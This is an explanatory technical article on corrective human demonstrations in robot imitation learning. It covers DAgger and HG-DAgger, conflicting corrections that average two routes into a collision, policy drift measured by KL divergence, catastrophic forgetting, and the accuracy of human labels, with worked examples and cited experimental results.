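# Corrective human demonstrations in imitation learning: inconsistent corrections, drift from the original policy, and how to design corrections that avoid both

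## What corrective demonstrations are and why they are used

Imitation learning trains a robot or software agent on recordings of someone doing a task. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes (camera images and joint angles, say) to what it does next. These policies make mistakes, and a common remedy is to have a person, called the operator, watch the policy at work and supply the actions it should have taken. The policy then trains on these corrective demonstrations along with the original recordings. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) uses the term "interactive imitation learning" for the whole cycle of training on demonstrations, running the policy in the real world, having a human teacher correct errors as they happen, and updating the policy.

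Corrections have a good record in robotics, but they can contradict the demonstrations already in the data, and retraining on them can change behaviour that worked before. Both problems arise largely because corrections come from situations the original demonstrations left out, which is also why they are useful.

### Hanging a mug

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, trained a Franka robot arm to pick up a mug and hang it on a rack. Each attempt lasts about 23 seconds and ends with the delicate part, lining up the handle with the rack while the two are touching. An operator demonstrates the task by moving a replica of the arm, whose joint movements the robot copies, while a computer records each command with the camera images. Behaviour cloning then uses supervised learning on these pairs to train a policy to output the command the operator gave for each image. This policy, before any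 corrections, is called the base policy, and it hung the mug in 6 of 25 test attempts.

Ai and colleagues then compared equal amounts of two kinds of extra data. The policy succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts with 100 more demonstrations, and in 23 of 25 with 100 correction trajectories collected over four rounds. Across all eight tasks in the study, more demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points, and corrections raised it by 68.3. In a simulated task where a robot opens a fridge and picks up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered the success rate from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90.0%.

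Twenty-five attempts is a small sample for any one task, and the budget is measured in trajectories, not operator time. In the two simulated tasks, a person chose when to step in and when to hand back control, but a motion planner produced the corrective movements, so those results don't reflect the unsteadiness of human movement. Still, corrections brought all eight tasks to at least 90%, and an improvement that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

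### Why small errors grow

The usual explanation is that the demonstrations cover the situations a skilled person encounters, which can differ from those the robot encounters. A skilled person closes the gripper squarely on the mug, carries it upright and meets the rack with the handle aligned, so nearly every recorded frame shows a good grasp and a good approach. A controller's state distribution is how often each situation occurs while that person or policy is in control. Behaviour cloning keeps the average error low over the person's state distribution, but the robot has to work under its own.

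Suppose the cloned policy grips the mug a centimetre too high. The mug tilts, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the demonstrations, and the policy has to extrapolate its next command. If that command is also slightly wrong, the next image will resemble the demonstrations even less. This build-up of mistakes is called compounding error. The robot has left the familiar (or in-distribution) states, which its training data cover well, and the data contain no examples of how to return.

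More demonstrations of the same kind do not necessarily help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to steer in a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track. Additional laps by the human driver did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and showed the learner little about how to recover from its own mistakes. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles.

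Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already derived a worst-case bound for the effect. Let a task take T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the cloned policy and π* the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square arises because each of the T steps carries a risk ε of a slip, and a slip that nobody can undo may spoil up to T steps. At a little over four decisions a second, hanging the mug takes about 100 decisions. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the excess cost can be as high as 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, the maximum for 100 steps, so the guarantee rules nothing out. An actual policy with an independent 1% risk at each step and no means of recovery would still lose about 37 of its 100 steps on average.

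Ross and colleagues obtained a much better bound on the excess cost, uTε, for a policy that has a low error rate in the states *it* reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1 and the same numbers, the bound falls from 100 to 1.

That comparison makes the second bound look somewhat better than it is. A value of u near 1 means that the expert can quickly recover from any single error. This is plausible for a slightly tilted mug, which an operator can re-grip within a few steps. If the mug has fallen and broken, u may be as large as T, and the advantage is gone. Also, ε in the cloning bound is the error rate on states the expert visits, while in the second bound it is the error rate on states the learned policies visit, where 1% may well be harder to reach.

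### Later doubts about the quadratic bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is not inherent in cloning. They ask how many demonstrations a learner needs, whereas Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it assigned to the expert's action. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only linearly with task length, provided that the expert is deterministic, the policy class can represent the expert exactly, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Under those conditions, no interactive method can do better on every task.

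The proof by Foster and colleagues counts whole attempts in which the policy and the expert disagree at least once. The share of such attempts is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, so moving from the expert's state distribution to the policy's adds no further factor of T. The quadratic term can return when each time step has its own parameters, or when the policy class cannot represent the expert. The second condition is hard to rule out with human operators, because they use information that the robot's cameras miss. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that depend on the problem.

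*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that the milder results depend on the learner matching the expert's action exactly with high probability. A learner can do that when choosing among a few buttons, but not when setting a robot's joint angles, where it is always slightly off. The paper constructs problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

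These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with task length when they cloned a simulated walking figure, which is also a continuous control problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify three things that help: demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path; diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise; and action chunks, which are short sequences of actions that the policy predicts at once and carries out before predicting again. The mug-hanging policy already used diffusion and action chunks, and it still failed 19 times out of 25.

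The argument for corrections therefore rests at least as much on experiments as on the T² bound. In these experiments, data from the policy's own failures improved the policy in ways that more clean demonstrations could not.

### DAgger and its human-gated form

The algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed for getting a low error rate in the policy's own states is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Most later work on corrections descends from it. It runs as follows:

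1. The expert performs the task a number of times, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy from the recordings.
2. That policy runs and reaches whatever states it reaches, bad ones included.
3. For every state visited, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. These new pairs of state and action join all the earlier data.
5. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats from step 2. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

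In step 2, the expert can also share control with the policy. At each moment, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. This is meant to stop a poor early policy from filling the dataset with useless states. Halving β each round made little difference in the *Mario* experiment, where the average distance per stage was 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the policy drove alone after the first round. In the racing game, after 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger had produced a controller that never fell off the track.

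The expert in the *Mario* experiment was a program that could easily name the right action for any state, which is harder for people. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that people steer badly when their steering has no effect on the car, because they get no feedback, and that randomly switching control between the person and the learned policy feels like a lag in the steering. Drivers may adapt to the lag or overcorrect, so the data then contain actions they would never have chosen with full control of the car.

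HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, lets the operator decide when to take over. The policy drives until the operator judges that the system has entered an unsafe state. The operator then takes full control, brings the system back to a safe state and returns control to the policy. The executed action is g·π_H + (1 − g)·π_N, where π_H is the human, π_N is the current policy, and g is 1 while the operator holds control and 0 otherwise. The dataset starts with the original demonstrations, and only the stretches with g = 1 are added to it. The next policy trains on the whole dataset.

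Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with behavioral cloning and DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All three methods started from the same 10,000 human labels and added as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the road test, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers caution that they had too little road data to draw statistical conclusions, though their simulations showed a similar pattern. HG-DAgger needs an operator who can spot danger and react in time.

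DAgger's uTε bound does not automatically carry over to HG-DAgger. The bound relies on DAgger collecting a label for every state the policy visits, and HG-DAgger has labels only where an operator chose to step in. HG-DAgger still seems to do well in practice. Ai and colleagues used it for all the correction results above, and the time operators spent in control per attempt fell by 72% over their four rounds.

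### Four forms of correction

DAgger and HG-DAgger already differ in what they ask of the operator, and two further forms are in use.

With labels given afterwards, the operator reviews a recording of the failed attempt and marks what the command should have been at each point. Of the forms of correction, this is the closest to step 3 of DAgger. The robot never executes the labeled commands, so whether they would have worked remains unknown.

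To record a fresh demonstration of a failed case, someone puts the mug back where it was when the policy failed, and the operator performs the task from there with no policy running. This differs from simply adding demonstrations, as in the comparison by Ai and colleagues, because the starting point comes from a known failure.

In a take-over correction, as in HG-DAgger, the operator's commands temporarily replace the policy's entirely. On Ai and colleagues' robots, a touch sensor in the replica arm's grip switches control to the operator when it detects their hand and back to the policy when they let go.

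In a delta correction, the policy keeps running and the operator adds an adjustment to its commands. If the mug is coming down two centimetres to the left of the rack, the operator pushes it to the right while the policy continues the descent. The correction is the difference between what the policy commanded and what the robot should do. This method has its own equipment requirements.

### Incoherent corrections and policy drift

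A correction is incoherent if it conflicts with other data for similar states, or if it records something other than what the operator intended.

Even a good operator can give corrections that conflict with the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations bring the mug to the rack from the left, and an operator who takes over halfway brings it in from the right. Both approaches hang the mug, but the dataset now contains two opposed commands for nearly the same image. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on their memory of what has just happened as well as on the present state, so even a single expert may respond differently when the same state recurs. Corrections are meant to disagree with the policy's action, so that kind of disagreement is not a sign of inconsistency.

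The other kind of incoherence is a mismatch between what the operator intended and what was recorded. A jerk as the operator takes the controls, or a pause while they work out what has gone wrong, can enter the data as if it were part of the skill. The overcorrections that Kelly and colleagues worried about are another example.

Policy drift is a departure from the base policy's behaviour in states that the corrections were not meant to affect. If corrections at the rack teach the robot to turn the handle before contact, that new movement is intended, however far it departs from the base policy. A change in how the robot reaches for the mug would be drift if the old reach worked. One way to measure drift is to average the distance between the new and old policies' actions over states outside the targeted set C, weighted by how often the base policy visited them. This gives little weight to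 states that the robot rarely reached before correction, such as letting go of a hung mug, where the base policy had little working behaviour to preserve.

Drift in this sense is not necessarily harmful, since a new reach may be as good as the old one. It also does not depend on how the new policy was trained. Ai and colleagues retrain from the same initial weights in every round rather than adjusting the previous policy, and the result can still differ from the base policy in places that no correction covered.

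A success rate alone doesn't distinguish drift from the intended change. The mug-hanging policy improved from 6 to 23 successes in 25 attempts, but the two remaining failures could be cases where the base policy also failed or cases where it succeeded. Running both policies from the same starting positions and comparing them attempt by attempt would show which.

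## How corrections make a policy inconsistent or pull it off course

Corrections can do harm even when each one shows a sensible way to do the task, because behaviour cloning fits one policy to the whole dataset. When two sensible examples differ, the result depends on the training loss, the flexibility of the policy and the number of examples of each kind.

### Averaging two routes

In an invented example, a robot arm has to carry a mug past a post. The mug's sideways position is −1 when it passes on the left and +1 when it passes on the right, and the post fills the space from −0.5 to +0.5. The dataset contains 80 demonstrations that go left and 20 corrections, from another operator, that go right. All 100 get the mug past the post.

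Suppose the policy outputs a single number a at this point, and training minimises the squared error. The best a is the one that minimises

0.8(a + 1)² + 0.2(a − 1)².

The minimum lies at the weighted average of the examples, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6. The mug still clears the post, but the gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. If the designer decides that 20 corrections are too few to make a difference and weights them to count for half the data, the average moves to 0 and the arm carries the mug into the post. Any weight between 25% and 75% on the corrections causes a collision, even though none of the demonstrations included one.

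A policy cloned with squared error generally tends toward the conditional mean, which is the average of the actions people took for a given observation (*Conditional Trajectory Peaks*, 2026). Predicting action chunks doesn't fix this by itself, because the average of a path to the left of the post and one to the right is a smooth path through the post. Averaging is harmless if the actions in between also work, as they would if one operator passed at −1 and the other at −0.8.

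### Keeping both routes but switching between them

Many recent policies, including the diffusion policy that hung the mug, draw their actions from a learned probability distribution. Such a generative policy can in principle learn both routes without taking a path between them. In the terms used by *ElevateHead* (2026), a mode is a group of demonstrations that do the task in much the same way, for example by going left, and a decision point is where the demonstrations divide between modes, such as the moment before the arm reaches the post. A policy commits if it then sticks to one mode for the rest of the attempt.

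A policy that has learned both modes may still switch between them during a single attempt. Suppose the arm makes five choices on its way past the post, each an independent draw with an 80% chance of left and a 20% chance of right. The chance that all five are the same is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, so in about two out of three attempts the arm changes sides at least once. If the corrections count for half the data, the chance that all five are the same falls to about 6%.

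*SEAM* (2026) describes policies that turn random noise into action chunks. Because each new chunk starts from fresh noise, consecutive chunks can land in incompatible modes even when the camera images are very similar. According to *IMLE Policy* (2025), this switching can make a robot oscillate, and it is a difficulty for any model that captures several modes accurately.

For most real policies, 33% is probably too pessimistic, because their choices are not independent. Once the arm has moved left, the camera shows it on the left, and the demonstrations from that position all continue left. If the chance of staying on the same side were 98% at each of the four remaining choices, all five would agree 92% of the time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues more generally that if every demonstration is smooth, a policy that reproduces their distribution perfectly, and has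 access to at least as much of the history as the demonstrator had, will also move smoothly, because jerky movements have zero probability in the data. The paper leaves open how much learning errors, including those caused by too few demonstrations, undermine this result.

Take-over corrections can weaken this protection because they begin wherever the policy has brought the arm. If the operator takes over when the arm is already on the left and moves it to the right, the dataset then contains a crossing movement in states where the demonstrations were previously consistent, and the policy may learn to cross there too.

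It is also unclear how often generative policies represent several modes. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions whether they do on popular robot benchmarks, including some that are supposed to be hard because demonstrators act in several ways.

### What conflicting data did in experiments

*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti et al., 2022) studied operators who did the same simulated tasks in different ways. For example, one operator picked up a nut by moving across the table and then down, while another moved down and then across. The researchers trained a base policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, then added demonstrations from one of four operators and retrained on the combined data.

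| Task | Base policy | Best result after additions | Worst result after additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut onto peg | 38.7% | 54.3% | 27.3% |
| Round nut onto peg | 13.3% | 26.7% | 7.3% |
| Hammer into drawer | 24.7% | 38.0% | 4.0% |

In the hammer task, adding five demonstrations from the wrong operator to the original 25 lowered the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%. In both nut tasks, adding more data from the operator who had supplied the base demonstrations gave the best result. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the losses occur because the retrained policy follows the base demonstrations for most of an attempt but overfits to the new ones in a small part of the state space. They expect this even of policies that can learn several modes.

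The operators also differed in skill, so some of the loss may come from poor demonstrations rather than conflicting ones. The additions were whole demonstrations, not corrections, and each figure averages only three training runs. But the incompatible operators gave more unlikely actions in familiar states, as one would expect if conflict caused much of the loss.

### Noise that hides a simple intention

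Corrections can mislead the policy even when they come from one operator using one strategy. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) models the recorded action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the person meant to show and ε is the error. Behaviour cloning should train on a*, but the data contain only a. A flexible policy fits the errors as well as the intended actions, so it learns a more complicated rule than the person had in mind.

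In the simplest example, the state is a single number s, and a simulated person means to demonstrate the action a = |s| − 0.5, whose graph is a V. Each recorded action has a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction. Ordinary behaviour cloning tries to fit these noisy points and learns a more complex curve than the V.

Random errors partly cancel when there are many examples. The errors in this case have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the average of 80 examples from nearly the same state would typically be off by 0.03, and the average of five by 0.13. An operator may supply only a handful of corrections for any one situation, so more of the noise remains. Errors repeated in every correction don't cancel. If the operator jerks the controls at every take-over, more corrections will teach the policy to jerk them more reliably.

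Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, treats each recorded action as a rough indication. It draws a set around the action containing everything within a radius Δ, on the assumption that the person may have meant any of these. For each recorded example, the loss comes to

H(π̂) − ln Z,

where Z is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole set, π̂ is the policy restricted to the set, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks one action inside the set, and it doesn't matter which. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so this freedom lets the policy settle on a simple rule that passes close to all the examples.

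With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. Raising Δ gives simpler rules, which may depart further from what the person showed. For actions scaled to a unit sphere, Sagheb and Losey suggest a radius Δ from 0.2 for skilled operators to 0.5 for people who often make mistakes. They report that the method produced better policies than existing offline methods, both with simulated noise and with data from 20 human demonstrators. Training took about five times as long as standard behaviour cloning.

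The method assumes that all the teachers are trying to show the same policy, but the two operators at the post are not. With a radius of 0.4, the sets around −1 and +1 don't overlap, so no action satisfies both operators. With a radius of 1, the only action in both sets is 0, which hits the post.

*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) warns that treating imperfect human actions as exact targets is particularly risky with expressive models. A squared-error policy would smooth away some of the operator's unsteadiness, but it would also blur together the left and right routes, which expressive models can keep apart.

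### Measuring drift

The distance between the old and new policies' actions is one way to measure drift. For policies that output probabilities, the usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the base policy's states:

drift = E over s ~ d₀ of KL(π₀(·|s) ‖ π₁(·|s)).

Here π₀ is the base policy, π₁ is the policy after training on corrections, and d₀ is the base policy's state distribution, excluding the states the corrections were meant to change. The KL divergence at a state s, in nats, is the average of ln(π₀(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) over actions a drawn from π₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical at s.

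The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the base policy always passed the post on the left and the new one does so 80% of the time, the divergence with the base policy first is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Swapping the policies makes it infinite, because the new policy sometimes takes an action that had zero probability under the base policy. Putting the base policy first makes the divergence increase as old behaviour is lost, which is the main worry with drift.

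If both policies output a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, and training has moved its mean by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125 nats per step, which is hard to spot in any one action. Over an attempt of 100 such steps it adds up to 12.5 nats, so a typical run of the base policy is about 270,000 times less probable under the new policy than under the base policy.

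The robot may still do the task well despite this divergence. If σ is 2 mm, the shift is 1 mm, which hardly matters in open space but might matter a good deal where the mug handle meets the rack. The divergence also depends heavily on how much the policy's actions vary to begin with. With a σ of 0.2 mm, the same 1 mm shift produces a divergence of 12.5 nats in a single step, and for a deterministic policy any shift makes the divergence infinite. For nearly deterministic policies, the distance between actions is easier to interpret.

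### Forgetting and limited capacity

Training on corrections can change a policy's actions in states that no correction covered, because the same parameters determine its actions in every state. If training uses only the corrections, the loss function doesn't penalize changes in other states. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when the policy loses earlier abilities as a result.

A policy with two parameters is enough to show how training on a correction alone can change an action that was already right. Let the action be a = ws + b, with w = 1 and b = 0 initially. In the familiar state s = 1, the policy outputs 1, which is right. In state s = 2 it outputs 2, and the operator corrects this to 3. Gradient descent on that correction alone ends at w = 1.4 and b = 0.2, which gives the correct action of 3 at s = 2 but raises the action at s = 1 to 1.6. Training on both examples would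 have led to w = 2 and b = −1, which gets both right, so the error came from leaving out the old data and not from a lack of capacity.

Without the parameter b, the policy is a = ws, and no value of w fits both states. The best compromise is w = 1.4, which outputs 1.4 where the correct action is 1 and 2.8 where it is 3. Including the old data limits the damage in this case but can't prevent it. Corrections make this kind of conflict more likely because they add states that the demonstrations left out, and the same parameters have to fit them all. Large neural networks are far more flexible, but extra parameters can't separate two situations that look the same to the cameras.

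Forgetting can be severe on real robots. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained a large pretrained policy on five single-arm tasks in turn, each time using only the new task's demonstrations. Its final average score was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for training on each task separately, and its score on the second task had fallen to zero. Mixing in stored demonstrations from earlier tasks raised the final average to 97.2.

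*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large policies can forget very little, but only if training still includes some old data. In one set of simulated tasks, the policy Pi0's performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of about 70 percentage points without old data and almost not at all with it. A few steps of further training could restore skills that seemed lost, so much of the underlying knowledge had survived.

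Both studies taught new tasks, while corrections usually concern a task the policy already does. The overlap between the old and new data might limit the damage, but it might also worsen it where similar images now come with different commands.

### Does distance from the base policy predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether models forget more when their KL divergence from the base model is larger. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates answers from an outside source as behaviour cloning does, with reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts and learns from a reward for success. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot policy, OpenVLA, to pick up a can in simulation. They measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks for the language model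 and on drawer tasks for the robot.

Across dozens of training settings, supervised fine-tuning improved the new task but weakened old abilities, while reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. To find out why, the researchers built a small image task on which they could train a network to completion many times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

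On the digit images, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the base and new models. A quadratic curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while curves based on how far the network's weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates. They don't report an R² for the robot.

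In one of their experiments, many different labellings of the digits were correct, so the researchers worked out which one was closest to what the base network already did. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore came from imitating answers far from the network's existing ones, not from imitation itself. The study involved no human corrections, but it suggests that an operator who can fix a mistake in two equally good ways should choose the one closer to what the policy usually does.

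Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on inputs from the new task, which correspond to the states that an operator is correcting. Corrections are meant to change the policy in those states, so this divergence is not the same as drift. The result concerns whether change in those states predicts losses elsewhere, and the researchers say they can't yet explain why it would. They also had not tested the link in the largest models.

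*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning forgets less, and traced this to training on the model's own current outputs. Corrections share that property only in part, because the states come from the policy but the actions come from a person. The paper also includes a simulation that connects forgetting with the two routes round the post. It represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves and trained a policy on examples of the new one only. By the time it had learned the new behaviour, a policy with a single peak had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a policy with two peaks had lost 0.12. Being able to represent several modes may therefore protect old behaviour as well as prevent averaging.

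The source of the examples seems to matter too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from one Qwen language model caused much broader forgetting in Gemma, a model from a different family, than in another Qwen model.

Some evidence suggests that forgetting does not simply increase with KL from the base model. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model in KL than a supervised one, yet had forgotten less. It kept about 68% of the internal components the base model relied on, compared with 52% for the supervised model. They studied only one model and started reinforcement learning from the supervised version, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two methods. But they measured KL on the old abilities rather than the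 new task, which is closer to drift as defined here. The finding is a reason not to treat a large drift figure as proof of damage.

### How drift can feed on itself

Operators usually correct a policy over several rounds, and drift in one round changes the situations they have to correct in the next. For example, corrections at the rack might also alter the robot's reach, so that it grips the mug at a new angle. The mug then arrives at the rack in a position that neither the demonstrations nor the earlier corrections cover. The operator has to make a larger correction, which pulls the policy further from its old behaviour, and the next attempt may start from an even less familiar position.

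Whether corrections keep growing from round to round depends on how much new error each one causes. If each correction causes half its own size in new error, a 4 cm correction is followed by corrections of 2 cm and then 1 cm. If each causes 1.2 times its own size, the corrections grow to 4.8 cm, 5.8 cm and 6.9 cm. These figures are illustrative, and the loop itself is plausible but has not been measured. Ai and colleagues recorded a drop in operator time, which suggests that corrections shrank. But they retrained on all the data in every round, so their result is weak evidence of what happens when each round trains only on the newest corrections.

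## Choosing between later labels, new demonstrations and live intervention

Later labels, new demonstrations and live intervention differ in who controls the robot while the new data is collected. With later labels, the policy is in control throughout, and the operator labels a recording of its attempt afterwards. In a new demonstration, the operator is in control throughout. In a live intervention, the two take turns or act together. DAgger's guarantee is a reason to prefer labels, because they cover the states the policy itself reaches. But the guarantee assumes that the expert can name the right action in those states, which people often find hard.

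### Labels against teleoperation

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of this with people. Ten Berkeley students each taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could only turn at its base and extend or retract, and a neural network chose its movements from an overhead camera image. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 cm or more from all the others.

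Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 attempts by policies trained on their own data. The order of these two tasks varied between students. To label an attempt, they watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have moved. Each student's data produced one policy trained on 60 demonstrations and another trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts.

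From 30 new starting arrangements, the policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%. The second group also made larger errors on trajectories held out from training:

| Average error on held-out data | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arm extension (mm) | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 3.4 ± 1.0 |
| Rotation (radians) | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.014 ± 0.003 |

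These errors are large for an arm that could move at most 10 mm and 0.026 radians in one step. Laskey and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but if the two groups are treated as independent, the gaps are only about 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors. A comparison within each student could be more precise. The held-out data also differed between the two groups, so the larger errors could come from inconsistent labels or from harder states reached during the policy's own attempts.

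### Labelling without feeling the effect

To check the labels, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to teleoperate five demonstrations each and then reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The labels had a correlation with the original commands of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, so the commands accounted for about 36% of the variation in the rotation labels and 5% in the extension labels. A policy's failed attempt is presumably harder to label than movements the students had just made themselves.

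The likely reason is that a labeller never sees what their command would have done. Someone steering the arm can ease off when they see the object start to slide. A labeller watching a video of the arm drifting right for ten frames has to guess how far each push would have moved it, and may mark "left" on all ten because the arm never responds. Kelly and colleagues had the same worry about drivers whose steering has no effect on the car.

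Many of the labels may have been useful despite the correlation of 0.22. If a student extended the arm at a nearly constant speed, the labels had little variation to match. A student who marked the right movements slightly too late would also get a low score. With five people, it is hard to tell how much either problem mattered.

### Harder states and simple policies

Even perfect labels can hurt a policy if its mistakes take it to states that need a different rule. Laskey and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated point mass that has to travel from (−15, −10) to the origin. Its mass is 1 in most of the plane but 4 in a region beyond the goal, where x and y both exceed 12. The same push changes its velocity a quarter as much there, so the expert uses one linear rule in the light region and another in the heavy one.

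The learner is limited to a single linear rule, fitted by least squares. The expert's demonstrations stay in the light region, and a learner trained on them eventually matched the expert. With DAgger, the learner strayed into the heavy region, and the expert labelled the correct actions there. No single linear rule fits both sets of labels, and over 200 trials the learner's average performance never reached the expert's. The one-parameter policy a = ws also could not fit the labels for both of its states, but here the learner did not need to visit the second region.

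Laskey and colleagues also proved that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In their example, a robot descends a tree by going left or right three times. The expert advises going left at the top, then left twice more if the robot is on the left side of the tree, or right twice more if it is on the right side. A robot that chooses left at the top slips and lands on the right side with probability μ = 1/4, while choosing right always works. The learner can only choose between two policies, "always left" and "always right", and adopts whichever agrees with more of the expert's labels so far.

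"Always left" is the better policy. It disagrees with the expert only after a slip, and then twice, so it averages 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 disagreements per attempt. "Always right" disagrees once per attempt, at the top. An expert demonstration is left-left-left with probability 3/4 and left-right-right with probability 1/4, so it contains 2.5 left actions and 0.5 right actions on average. A learner that sees enough demonstrations will therefore choose "always left".

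Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration. With probability 1/4 the expert slipped, right wins by two votes to one, and the learner adopts "always right". All its attempts then go down the right side, where the expert again answers left-right-right. Each attempt adds two votes for right and one for left, so the learner never switches to left. If it starts from four demonstrations instead, there are 12 votes. Counting a 6–6 tie as a win for left, right wins only if the expert slipped all four times, which has probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256.

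This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states DAgger has collected. On the attempts that go down the right side, "always right" disagrees with the expert's labels once and "always left" disagrees twice, so the comparison favours "always right", the policy that led the robot there.

The theorem depends on a learner with two policies that both ignore the robot's position. A policy that could distinguish the two sides of the tree would fit every label and still go left at the top. Laskey and colleagues note that a more flexible policy is one remedy, though it may need more data. The theorem therefore has little bearing on modern neural networks, except where two situations produce the same camera images.

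DAgger can also do better than demonstrations when the policy is simple. Laskey and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grid worlds with a simulated expert. DAgger did better when the policy was a linear classifier, and the two were about equal when it was a deep decision tree, even with noisy labels.

### Learning each person's labelling habits

If people mislabel in consistent ways, software can learn to correct their errors. *MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, tested this in a driving simulator, where people taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Everyone first watched the same set of prepared drives and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. A path planner and a controller supplied the correct steering at each moment, so the researchers could measure each person's errors.

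A neural network trained on data from 76 people takes in the labels from just before to just after a given moment, along with a few numbers describing the person's style. It predicts the difference between the right label and the one the person gave, which is then added to the given label to correct it. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only the style numbers are fitted to their answers on the prepared drives.

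Another 42 people then taught the car by demonstration, by ordinary DAgger and by DAgger with corrected labels. On the prepared drives, the method improved this group's labels by 37.6%. Cars trained on corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained by cloning demonstrations. The advantage over ordinary DAgger was larger for people who tended to label late (r = 0.36). On average, cars trained with ordinary DAgger ended up closer to the ball than those trained by cloning, so uncorrected labels are not always worse than demonstrations.

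The method corrects for habits, such as turning the wheel too far or too late, but it can't predict random mistakes. It assumes that a person's habits carry over from the prepared drives to the new task, but Schrum and colleagues expect those habits to change over longer use. Most participants were students, and they labeled only a wheel angle. On a robot arm with many joints, the designer would also need a way to compute the correct labels for calibration.

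### What a label is worth

Theoretical results since 2016 have become more favourable to labels, provided that the labels are accurate. Foster and colleagues showed that no interactive method beats cloning on every task, but they measured data in whole trajectories. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) instead count labelled states and assume that one label takes as much effort as C steps of demonstration. Their version of DAgger collects one label per attempt and updates the policy straight away.

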